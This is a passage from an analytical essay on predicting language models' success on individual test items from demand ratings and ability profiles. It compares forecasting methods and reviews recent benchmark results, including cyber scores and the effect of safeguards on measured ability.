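The DeepSeek results show that the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o in particular. But when the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reads the items in both methods, the rubrics predict random items and new tasks less well than fine-tuning does, and their advantage on new benchmarks shrinks from 0.055 to 0.022. More than half of the original advantage therefore seems to come from using a stronger model to read the items. The rubrics remain better calibrated, with an error of 0.042 on new benchmarks against 0.121 for the fine-tuned model.

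The single difficulty rating predicts success on new benchmarks surprisingly well, with an AUROC of 0.699, slightly above the fine-tuned Llama's. For the two largest distilled Qwen models, it ranks items slightly better than the 19 ratings together (0.703 against 0.691, and 0.710 against 0.703). On average, though, the 19 ratings have an AUROC 0.048 higher, and their calibration error is less than half as large (0.038 against 0.090). A single difficulty rating for each item is different from a single ability for each model, which requires a separate test.

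The researchers tried two existing taxonomies as well. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, sorts tasks into six levels from recalling knowledge to evaluating it. Miller and Tang's has six categories of work that people give to language models, such as summarising and retrieving information. On new benchmarks, Bloom's levels have an AUROC of 0.582 and Miller and Tang's categories 0.558. Adding the single difficulty rating raises these to 0.706 and 0.711. (The captions of the supplement's tables for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped, and the figures here follow the ADeLe averages quoted in those captions.)

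Zhou and colleagues say that ADeLe beats all these alternatives by a large margin. That is fair for random items, where ADeLe has an AUROC of 0.838 and the best alternative has 0.765. But the margin falls to 0.036 on new benchmarks, which are closer to the problem the method is meant to solve.

On random items, predictions from ADeLe's 19 ratings are very well calibrated, with an error of about 0.011, but predictions from the single rating have an even lower error of 0.001. A forest using the single rating needs only to learn the success rate at each of five difficulty levels to be well calibrated on more items of the same kind. Good calibration is much harder to achieve on new benchmarks, where the full set of ratings has a clear advantage.

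### How many scales the forecasts need

To find out which measures matter, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the values of one measure at a time and recorded how much worse the forecasts became. They used the results to choose the six most important: calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, formal-science knowledge, conceptualisation and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. They also tried combining related measures into 11 broad ones by taking the highest value in each group. In other tests, they removed the three measures that don't represent an ability or kind of knowledge (atypicality, volume and unguessability), or used only those three.

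| Input and method | Random items | New tasks | New benchmarks | Calibration error, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 measures, forest | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 | 0.038 |
| 11 broad scales, forest | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 | 0.042 |
| Six most important measures, forest | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.056 |
| All except the three extraneous measures, forest | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 0.042 |
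| Three extraneous measures only, forest | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 | 0.089 |
| All 19 measures, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.059 |

Six measures are almost as good as 19 for ranking items from new benchmarks. The difference of 0.005 is smaller than the effect of having DeepSeek-V3 rate the items instead of GPT-4o (0.008). For o1, the six measures are better than the full set (0.737 against 0.710), probably because the forest uses some of the other ratings to learn patterns that hold only in the training benchmarks. The extra ratings help more on random items, and they improve calibration on new benchmarks. A developer who wants to compare the risk of failure across requests could use the six measures and save about two thirds of the rating cost, but the full set is easier to justify when the developer needs an accurate probability.

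The comparison slightly overstates how well the six measures perform, because the researchers picked them using results from the whole battery, including the benchmarks they later held out. A stricter test would choose the measures again each time, using only the training benchmarks. When Zhou and colleagues added ratings one at a time in order of importance, the AUROC levelled off after about eight, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The gains continued for longer when they added ratings in random order.

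The choice of six also depends on the models and items tested. Logical reasoning ranks second in importance for the Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's, but it isn't in the top ten for the distilled Qwen models. Shuffling can also understate the importance of a rating that correlates with others, because the forest can get much of the same information from them. A scale such as social cognition can look unimportant simply because the battery hardly tests it.

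Zhou and colleagues therefore advise against discarding scales on the basis of one set of benchmarks, which is sound advice for anyone who wants to cover new kinds of work. But the same results don't show that forecasts need all 18 scales. On text benchmarks like these, about six to eight well-chosen measures contain most of the predictive information. The case for keeping more depends mainly on whether they help explain failures, improve calibration, or predict success on tasks that differ from those in the battery.

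The three extraneous measures alone (how familiar an item is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess) predict whether a model will solve random items with an AUROC of 0.742. The researchers treat this mainly as a flaw in existing benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the same measures reach only 0.644, and removing them from the full set lowers the AUROC by 0.016, so most of the predictive accuracy there doesn't depend on them.

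Logistic regression is simpler than a forest. Each rating changes the log odds of success by a fixed amount per level, whatever the item's other demands, so unlike a forest, it can't represent a rule such as "hard reasoning matters only if the item also needs advanced knowledge". On new benchmarks, the two methods do equally well for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the smallest Llama model, and logistic regression does slightly worse for GPT-4o (0.814 against 0.826). It does much worse for reasoning models. For o1, it scores 0.607, compared with 0.710 for the forest and 0.672 for GPT-4o's single difficulty rating. More scales therefore don't guarantee better forecasts, because nineteen weights fitted to one set of benchmarks can predict success on another set less well than one rough rating.

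### Combining abilities without training

An evaluator who has a model's ability profile and an item's demands might hope to compare them directly, without training a forest. Zhou and colleagues tested a formula for this. For each scale, it subtracts the item's demand d from the model's ability a and converts the difference into a probability:

p = σ(a − d)

This is the same kind of curve that the researchers fit to estimate abilities, but with one slope for every scale and every model. The formula then adds g, the chance of a correct guess according to the unguessability rating, and combines all 19 values with a generalised mean:

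S = ((p₁ʳ + p₂ʳ + … + p₁₈ʳ + gʳ) / 19)^(1/r)

The parameter r determines how much a low value pulls down S. When r = 1, S is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, S approaches the geometric mean, which gives low values more influence. S approaches the lowest value when r is very negative and the highest value when r is very large.

| Value of r | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.738 | 0.206 |
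| 0.25 | 0.757 | 0.106 |
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.741 | 0.137 |

The formula's best AUROC, 0.757, isn't comparable with the forest's 0.747 on new benchmarks, because the researchers don't describe any held-out data for the formula and its ability estimates come from the same battery. The fairest comparison is with the forests' results on random items, where all 19 ratings give 0.838 and the single difficulty rating, obtained by asking GPT-4o one question, gives 0.729. The formula probably doesn't overfit much, because it can adjust only 18 abilities and the choice of r to fit thousands of items. But the ability profile as used here ranks items only slightly better than the single difficulty rating. It is also badly calibrated, so it can't yet replace a trained assessor when the actual probability matters.

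Part of the problem is how the formula handles guessing. The chance of guessing correctly, g, should matter only when the model lacks an ability that the item needs, but a low g lowers the forecast even when the model has them all. Open-ended items have a g close to 0. If g were 0, a model certain to meet all 18 demands would get a forecast of only (18/19)⁴ = 81% with r = 0.25, and zero with the geometric mean. This may be one reason why the geometric mean has a calibration error of 0.312 for o1.

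The four-ability example in Zhou and colleagues' preprint, in which the model falls short only on the second scale, shows how much depends on the combining rule. Leaving out guessing, the four probabilities are:

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

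Different rules turn these values into very different forecasts.

| Combining rule | Forecast of success |
|---|---|
| Multiply the probabilities | 7% |
| Take the lowest probability | 12% |
| Geometric mean (r = 0) | 52% |
| Generalised mean with r = 0.25 | 57% |
| Ordinary average of the probabilities | 67% |
| Compare average ability with average demand | 73% |

Only the two strictest rules clearly predict failure, as the preprint does. The rule with r = 0.25, which had the best AUROC in the researchers' own test, gives the model a better than even chance of success. A forecast therefore requires deciding how far a strength can offset a weakness, even when all four abilities and all four demands are known exactly.

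The means also depend on abilities that should be irrelevant. The item makes no demand on the first and fourth scales, but the model's abilities there still affect the result. Leaving them out lowers the geometric mean from 52% to 34%. The dilution is much worse in a profile with 18 scales. If the model falls two levels short on one scale and is three levels above the demand on the other 17, the geometric mean is 85%, although the model has only a 12% chance of meeting the demand it falls short of. A better formula would ignore scales with a demand of zero and might give more weight to scales where a shortfall has usually led to failure.

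The trained forest avoids these choices because it learns from results how the demands combine for a particular model, which is probably one reason it does better. But it can learn only from combinations that appear often enough in its training data. For a rare combination, such as very hard social reasoning with almost no specialist knowledge, the forest's prediction depends on the most similar items in that data, while a formula's prediction depends on the rule the evaluator chose.

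### Later uses of demand ratings

Several studies from 2026 have built on demand ratings, though they mostly address other questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict success from a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, as well as its abilities. Seven of its authors also worked on ADeLe, so it isn't an independent check.

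More ability is never a disadvantage in the usual formulas, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15). An overcautious model might take the $10, and a reckless one might try for the $500. The researchers therefore have GPT-4.1 rate each item with a range of acceptable propensities instead of one demand level. A model's chance of success is highest in the middle of the range, about 50% at either end, and lower beyond it:

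P(success) = A × σ(k(θ − lower limit)) × σ(k(upper limit − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, k determines how sharply success falls at the limits, and the constant A makes the highest probability 1. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter formula for an ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red or blue, and willingness to answer without knowing. They report that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that propensities and abilities together predicted better than either alone. This suggests that an ability profile leaves out some causes of failure. But the researchers pushed the models towards one extreme or the other of each propensity, and wrote easy questions so that models would rarely fail for lack of ability, so propensities probably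 explain a smaller share of failures in ordinary use.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) addresses the weak link between demand levels and human performance. It applies the ADeLe ratings to test items with known human success rates, adjusts those rates with a language model's help to estimate how the whole world's population would do, and converts the results into difficulty levels on a common scale. Better human calibration would make a level 4 rating easier to interpret, but it wouldn't necessarily improve forecasts of a model's success. A random forest's splits depend only on the order of the ratings, so moving every level-4 item to 4.5 would leave its forecasts on those items unchanged.

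*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) infers capability profiles from demand ratings on 19,535 items. Difficult items are even scarcer in its battery than in ADeLe's. No item reaches level 5 on any scale, and few reach level 4. Every item requires language, but 97% of them require it only at level 1 or 2. If a strong model solves nearly all of those, we can infer that its language ability is above 2 but not how far above. The researchers check whether their method can estimate such abilities correctly. A useful profile needs correct estimates, but they don't establish that the profile predicts success at work.

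None of these three studies repeats the unseen-benchmark comparison that produced the AUROC of 0.747. A convincing replication would use benchmarks unrelated to the original 20 and report a separate AUROC for each. It would need to include newer reasoning models, for which there is the least reason to trust the original forecasts. It would also need a baseline in which a model as strong as the rater directly estimates the chance of success on each item.

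## Changes in training and scale that raise some abilities more than others

Two abilities can be separate even if they rise together in every model tested so far. Among children, vocabulary and shoe size are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but reading lessons improve only vocabulary. Language models' abilities similarly rise together because developers put more money, compute and text into each new generation. Researchers can test whether two abilities are separate by looking for a change that raises one more than the other.

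Unequal gains alone don't show that more than one ability rose, because a rise in a single ability can also produce them. Under the two-parameter item response formula, the log odds of success on each test change by the size of the rise multiplied by that test's slope. They therefore increase more on a test with a steep slope than on one with a shallow slope, even if both measure the same thing. But the ratio between the two gains should be the same whatever caused the rise. The gains in log odds below are invented.

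| Change | Knowledge test | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reasoning training | +0.2 | +1.2 |

If both tests measured one ability, the first row would mean that the knowledge test has twice the slope of the reasoning test. Reasoning training that adds 1.2 to the reasoning test would then add 2.4 to the knowledge test. It adds only 0.2, so one ability can't account for both rows. Simpler evidence would be two models that rank in opposite orders on the two tests, by margins too large to be noise. A single ability can't produce that reversal unless having more of it lowers scores on one of the tests.

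### Model size and reasoning training

Zhou and colleagues report a pattern much like the one in the invented table. Among their 15 models, levels on the knowledge scales mostly follow model size. Reasoning models, even the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, have higher levels for quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and social cognition. On items that demand a lot of social cognition or skill at finding relevant information, the reasoning models still succeed fairly often, while the others generally plateau around level 4. The exception is spatio-physical reasoning, where the small distilled models do poorly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may need both a chain of thought and a large model.

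The distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters solves 69.8% of the battery, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is 29 times larger, solves 68.3%. Their overall scores are nearly equal, but if they follow the general pattern, Llama should know more and Qwen should reason better. Llama would then be the better choice for a trivia task and Qwen for a logic task.

Adding parameters helps less at the top of the size range. In the Llama and distilled Qwen families, Zhou and colleagues' *Nature* supplement shows only a small gain from the second-largest model to the largest on nearly every ability scale. These last increases in size are also proportionally smaller than some earlier ones, but that doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Llama's log odds of solving an item in the battery rise by about 0.8 per tenfold increase in parameters from 11 to 90 billion, but by only about 0.3 from 90 to 405 billion.

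These comparisons use existing models, which differ in several ways at once. The distilled Qwen models were originally trained on different text from the Llama models. Unlike the Llama models, they also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and had no reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's preferences between answers). The 15 models don't include the same Qwen models before distillation, which would be the natural comparison. GPT-4o and o1 come from the same developer, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of either.

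Reasoning models also write far more text per question, so some of their advantage may come from the extra reasoning rather than from changes made in training. An evaluator could check this by testing the same model with a short and a long reasoning limit.

The gain in social cognition is the least certain. It was measured on only about 300 items, and because an item can require several abilities, a model that improves only at logic could also score higher on social cognition. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that a chain of thought helps models separate what is true from what each character believes.

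The small reasoning models still score lower on knowledge than the very large models do. This gap is harder to attribute to the overlap between demands, because that overlap would raise a reasoning model's knowledge levels along with its logic levels. The separation between knowledge and reasoning is therefore the best supported in these data.

### Steady progress on every scale

A 2026 analysis plotted the ADeLe levels of 21 models against their release dates. It combined the 18 scales into ten groups and, for each group, fitted a straight line through the models that did at least as well as every earlier model. All ten lines rose, and all fitted well except perhaps the one for attention and scanning. By the end, every line had passed level 5. The volume scale is logarithmic, so its straight line means that the length of the tasks models can handle grew exponentially.

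Ten rising lines could reflect a single ability or ten separate abilities that developers improve at the same time. Suppose two abilities each rise by one level a year for three years, and each model deviates from the two trends by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3 levels. If releases are spread evenly over the period, the trend contributes a variance of 0.75 to each ability and the deviations contribute 0.09. The two abilities then correlate at 0.75/0.84 = 0.89 across models, although the correlation is zero once the trend is removed.

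Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing whether a model that is unusually good at logic for its release date is also unusually good at, say, social science. Lines fitted to record holders can't show this, because a different model can hold the record in each group. The lines also can't fall, because the method leaves out any model that does worse than an earlier one.

Even so, all ten groups have recent records, which an ability that had stopped improving would not have. This is some evidence against the idea that one permanently weak ability will hold models back, though the analysis calls it mild. The tests involve only text, the data include no Claude models, and levels above 5 are extrapolated.

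*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which extends the ECI by estimating four abilities for each model, suggests less uniform progress. The best models' agentic ability seems to be improving faster with the latest releases, while progress on the other abilities shows no sign of slowing. If recent rates continue, models will pass a committee of human experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027 but won't pass the best human performers on abstract puzzles until mid-2028. The agentic date is especially uncertain because few people have taken the agentic tests.

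### Disabling parts of a model

Testing one model before and after a change removes differences between model families from the comparison. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) did this by disabling the parameters that seemed to matter most for a particular ability.

They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and contextual recall (finding details in a passage), and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every parameter, they then estimated how much the model's error on those questions depended on it:

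importance = |gradient of the error × value of the parameter|

Next, they set the most important 1.024% of the parameters to zero and ran ten benchmarks. They did this only in the layers that process each token separately, because disabling parameters throughout the network made the model incoherent and cut its GSM8K accuracy from 77% to about 10%. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's above-chance performance that it loses:

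impact = (original score − score after disabling) / (original score − chance score)

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results often didn't match the benchmarks' labels. LogiQA, which is meant to test logic, depended most on temporal and commonsense reasoning. GSM8K depended most on long-term knowledge and on understanding how things in a passage are related, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Disabling some abilities raised accuracy on LogiQA by one or two percentage points. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant abilities can mislead a model, though changes that small could also be noise.

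The contradictions may mean that the labels are wrong, or that the method doesn't isolate the named abilities. Kim and colleagues publish accuracies for two of the abilities, which allows a rough check.

| Disabled ability | GSM8K (maths problems) | Natural Questions Open (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 17.9% |
| Contextual recall | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 13.6% |

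Disabling the parameters associated with quantitative reasoning removes 4% of the model's performance on maths problems and 24% of its performance on factual questions. If those parameters mainly served quantitative reasoning, performance should have fallen more on the maths problems than on the factual questions. Disabling the parameters associated with contextual recall causes larger drops on both benchmarks (5% and 33%), so it may harm the model more in general.

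Researchers who study brain injuries look for a crossed pattern, in which one injury mainly impairs one task and another injury mainly impairs a second task. These four results don't show that pattern, but they cover only two of the ten abilities that Kim and colleagues tabulated for a different purpose. Other pairs of abilities might show it.

Human experts matched 92.2% of a sample of the questions to the intended ability. This is evidence that the questions test the intended abilities, but a parameter that matters for answering them may also matter for reading any multiple-choice question.

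Kim and colleagues also compared the profiles with those from a Qwen and a Mistral model of similar size. The similarity scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64. They treat values above 0.5 as broad agreement, but two unrelated profiles of ten evenly spread random numbers, rescaled in the same way, would average well above 0.7 by the published formula. The study is therefore weak evidence that these ten abilities are separate, though it is still good evidence that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it requires.

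### Uneven gains in the newest models

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, the highest score on the ECI, 167. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores for both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 15 capability benchmarks, not counting combined indices. Astra scores higher on 14 of them but lower on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, with 57.2% to Fable's 65.0%.

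The same table can be used to compare two upgrades, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. If a single ability determined scores, the log-odds gains from the two upgrades should be roughly proportional across benchmarks. These are the gains on seven of the 14 benchmarks with scores for all four models.

| Benchmark | Sol to Astra | Fable 5 to 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | +2.12 | 0.00 |
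| Terminal-Bench Science | +1.84 | +1.41 |
| AutomationBench | +1.16 | +0.78 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +0.84 | +0.45 |
| ExploitGym (cyberattacks) | +0.53 | +0.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | +0.31 | +0.17 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | +0.07 | −0.12 |

Apart from FrontierMath, the two columns are in nearly the same order, and across all 14 benchmarks the two companies' gains have a rank correlation of about 0.7. Much of the unevenness within each upgrade is therefore common to both companies. This pattern would appear if the benchmarks measured a single ability with different slopes, or if the two companies were working on the same skills.

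Astra's gain on FrontierMath, which looks like a clear exception, is sensitive to the result on a single problem. Epoch AI's corrected version of this tier has only 43 problems, and Astra failed about one. If it had failed two, its gain would have been about 1.4 instead of 2.1.

The 7.8-percentage-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is much too large to be sampling noise, since the test has about 2,500 questions and the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.4 points. All three Claude models in the table beat Astra on this test, including Claude Opus 5, which scores 63.6% there but is far behind Astra on FrontierMath (73.2% to 97.6%). The advantage seems to be shared across the Claude family, like the "Claudiness" component in Epoch AI's earlier analysis.

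Differences in test set-up could explain more of the gap. A score "with tools" depends on which tools a model gets, how well its search works and how long it is allowed to work. OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort levels, and ran its own models in a research environment that can differ from the public product.

Software settings can greatly affect a model's score on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra, using software with two settings changed from the standard. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its standard software on the day of the launch. The model's parameters were the same in both tests.

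Even a general index can rank models differently when its contents change. In OpenAI's table, which uses version 4.1.1 of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra is 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 and 0.3 points ahead of Sol. Artificial Analysis had moved to a newer version by 9 September, when it reported that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and was six points ahead of Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

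Selective reporting casts more doubt on Astra's wins than on its loss. Of the 34 capability rows in OpenAI's table, 18 have no score for Fable 5.1, and several of the tests are OpenAI's own. A company has an obvious reason to choose tests on which its model does well, but little reason to publish one that its model lost by nearly eight points. The loss is therefore fairly credible evidence that the two models have different strengths, although different tools could explain some of the gap.

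A second reversal followed in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench by 53.9% to 51.4% in Anthropic's own figures, collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). This reversal is weaker because the gap is only 2.5 points, and on a test of 500 tasks, for example, the standard error of such a difference would be about three points. Fable 5.2 also raised Anthropic's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools to 74.2%.

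Some differences may not appear in benchmark tables. In the newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, as more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, but it concerns qualities that general indices mostly leave out, such as how pleasant a model is to work with.

### Cyber ability and the general index

Cyber ability matters more for safety than most of these differences. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that performance on its cyber tasks was rising faster than before. But the highest ECI score kept roughly to its previous pace, rising from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 to 15 that Epoch AI had measured for the recent trend.

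The cyber results cover long attacks as well as short exercises. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, so it barely moves when progress speeds up in one field, and someone who watched only the ECI could have missed the faster progress in cyber. But the two trends have different units, and cyber progress can speed up without a separate cyber ability. Each extra ECI point could have started to raise cyber scores by more than before, as happens when models reach the steep part of a test's S-curve.

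OpenAI's table gives better evidence of a separate cyber ability. From Sol to Astra, the score on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can figure out how software works without its source code, rose from 55.9% to 88.0%. The score on LifeSciBench, a biology benchmark, rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%. The gain in log odds is about 100 times larger on SRE-Bench, and would still be about 20 times larger if the true rise on LifeSciBench were two points. The two benchmarks' slopes are unlikely to differ that much. But cyber ability is hardly uniform, since the gain on ExploitGym was less than a third of the gain on SRE-Bench.

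Part of a high cyber score may come from familiarity with old software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100%. Astra's lead over Sol on the recent flaws still suggests a large real improvement.

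Safeguards can also make a model seem weaker than it is. OpenAI ran the exploit tests with Astra's production safeguards switched off, but the public version refuses to write such attacks. TecAdmin describes Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with fewer cyber and biology safeguards on Mythos. An evaluator could mistake Fable's refusals for a lack of cyber ability and give the two products different profiles even though they have the same abilities.

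OpenAI has since made a dedicated cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, available only to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that in testing it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. This result doesn't show whether the model's other abilities also rose. If GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra share a base model, running both on the same general and cyber tests with safeguards off would show how far a developer can raise cyber ability without changing other abilities.

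## Testing one ability against several on held-out data

Ruan and colleagues needed only a few components to forecast models' benchmark scores, while ADeLe uses 19 measures to forecast success on single items. These results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. A component describes how models differ on the same tests, while the AUROC that Zhou and colleagues report for each model describes how well a predictor separates the items that model solves from those it fails.

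### Why one ability is compatible with many demands

Suppose that each model m has a single ability θ. Suppose also that the difficulty of item i is a weighted sum of its demands d, with the same weights w for every model, as in the linear logistic test model:

log odds of success = θₘ − (w₁dᵢ₁ + w₂dᵢ₂ + … + w₁₈dᵢ₁₈)

Comparing two models on the same item cancels the item's demands and leaves only the difference in ability, while comparing two items for the same model leaves only the difference in demands.

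AUROC for a single model uses the second comparison. In each pair of a solved and a failed item, both predictions contain the same ability θ, so changing θ can't change their order. A predictor that used an arbitrary value of θ would therefore have the same AUROC as one that used the model's true ability, although the arbitrary value would give badly calibrated probabilities.

In an invented example with two demands, logic has a weight of 0.8 and knowledge a weight of 0.5. A puzzle needs logic at level 4 and knowledge at level 1, so its difficulty is 3.7. A history question needs logic at level 1 and knowledge at level 3, so its difficulty is 2.3. The third model in the table has its own weights, 0.3 for logic and 1.0 for knowledge.

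| Model | Chance on the puzzle | Chance on the history question |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 3, shared weights | 33% | 67% |
| Ability 4, shared weights | 57% | 85% |
| Ability 3, own weights | 69% | 43% |

The first two models differ only in overall ability, but predicting their answers still requires both demand scales. One ability each would still be enough to describe a thousand more models with the shared weights. For the third model, the puzzle is easier than the history question, so that model needs a different description.

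A high AUROC from 18 demand scales is therefore evidence that items differ in many ways. It is evidence against a single ability only if the weights differ between models. This follows from the formula, and Zhou and colleagues don't test it. It also holds if difficulty is a more complicated function of the demands, such as the rules a random forest learns, as long as the function is the same for every model.

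*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives some reason to expect similar weights. It proposes that one ability may be enough for language models because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text, and it checks this on five MMLU subjects. However, Paquin and Jain found that abilities on MMLU's two halves correlate at 0.965, which makes it an easy test of the hypothesis. Developers also now put much more effort into reasoning training, which could make models' weights diverge.

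Under the two-parameter formula, a weak model and a strong one can differ in which of two items they are more likely to answer correctly even if only one ability matters, so different item orders don't always require different weights. Suppose one item has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and another has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. A model with an ability of −1 has a 38% chance of answering the first correctly and a 5% chance on the second, while a model with an ability of 2 has chances of 73% and 95%. Comparing two models with the same overall ability is a clearer test, because a single ability would give them the same chance on every item.

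### When a profile improves the forecast

In another invented example, two models take a test with two equally common types of item. Model A solves 80% of the logic items and 40% of the knowledge items, and Model B does the reverse. Both models solve 60% overall, and both types of item have an average success rate of 60%. A formula with one ability per model and one difficulty per type therefore predicts that each model will solve 60% of each type.

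| | Logic | Knowledge | One-ability forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% for both |
| Model B | 40% | 80% | 60% for both |

The expected Brier score of a forecast is the unavoidable uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of success, plus the squared gap between the forecast and p. Profiles give the correct probabilities, so their expected score is the average of 0.16 and 0.24, or 0.20. The one-ability forecasts are always off by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 and raises the score to 0.24. The within-model AUROC is 0.71 with profiles and 0.50 with one ability.

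Now suppose Model A solves 80% of the logic items and 60% of the knowledge items, while Model B solves 60% and 40%. The best-fitting one-ability formula predicts 79.1% and 60.9% for A, and 60.9% and 39.1% for B. Its forecasts are off by less than a percentage point, so profiles would improve the Brier score by about 0.0001, from 0.2201 to 0.2200. Profiles wouldn't change the AUROC, because both methods rank logic items above knowledge items for both models.

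A profile for Model A would still show a higher success rate in logic than in knowledge. That difference doesn't improve the forecast, because Model B shows nearly the same difference and the difficulties of the two item types already account for it. A profile helps only when the gap between two models changes from one item type to another.

Stewart and colleagues found that using separate abilities lowered the Brier score on HarmBench by 0.018. By the same arithmetic, that would correspond to a typical correction of about 13 percentage points if the new forecasts were exactly right.

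A small average gain can also include a large benefit for some users. If a profile corrects forecasts by 20 percentage points on 5% of the items and changes nothing elsewhere, the Brier score falls by only 0.002 overall, but by 0.04 for a firm whose work consists entirely of those items.

### One forest for all 15 models

Zhou and colleagues come close to testing whether models share the same weights. They trained a separate random forest for each model and also a "universal assessor", a single forest that uses all 15 models' results and takes the model's identity as an extra input. (The caption of their results table lists only six demand measures, but the text describes all 19.) The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

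| Test | Separate forests | Universal assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.838 (0.020) |
| New tasks | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.812 (0.029) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.038) | 0.735 (0.049) |

The researchers conclude that the two methods give very similar results, even though the single forest has 15 times as much data. They suggest a fuller description of each model might improve the single forest.

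We would expect similar AUROCs if mostly the same items were difficult for all the models. But the universal assessor isn't a one-ability predictor, because it takes the model's identity as an input. A tree can separate o1 from the other models and learn rules that apply only to o1, so the forest could in principle contain 15 different sets of rules. The extra data is also less useful than its size suggests, because it consists of more results on the same 16,108 items and adds no new combinations of demands.

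The results for individual models are mixed. On new benchmarks, o1's AUROC falls from 0.710 with its own forest to 0.671 with the universal one, and GPT-4o's falls from 0.826 to 0.799. The scores for the two largest distilled Qwen models hardly change. The drop for o1 might mean that other models' results are a poor guide to which items o1 will fail, or it might come from how the forest handles the identity variable.

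Llama-3.1-405B and the distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters provide a better test, because they solve almost the same share of the battery. If one ability determined their results, they would have nearly the same chance on every item, and a predictor would work about equally well for both. The universal assessor's AUROCs are quite different:

| Test | Llama-3.1-405B | Distilled Qwen, 14 billion |
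|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.870 | 0.828 |
| New tasks | 0.846 | 0.808 |
| New benchmarks | 0.792 | 0.693 |

On random items, the gap is about ten times its standard error if we treat the items as independent. This is strong evidence against the simplest one-ability account, though Zhou and colleagues don't make the comparison. It doesn't show that the two models have different strengths. The same items could be hard for both models, but Qwen could be less consistent than Llama, failing more easy items and solving more hard ones. One extra number, for how sharply a model's success falls as difficulty rises, would describe that.

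Testing each model's forest on the other model's results would help distinguish these explanations. If Qwen is only less consistent, a forest trained on Llama's results should rank Qwen's items about as well as Qwen's own forest does. If the models have different strengths, Qwen's own forest should do better. The researchers have the data for this test but don't report doing it.

The importance of each measure gives a weaker hint that the model families have different strengths. Natural-science knowledge is the fourth most important measure for the distilled Qwen models but isn't in the top ten for the OpenAI or Llama models. However, a measure's importance also depends on how many items lie near the limit of a model's ability, so even models with identical weights could produce different rankings.

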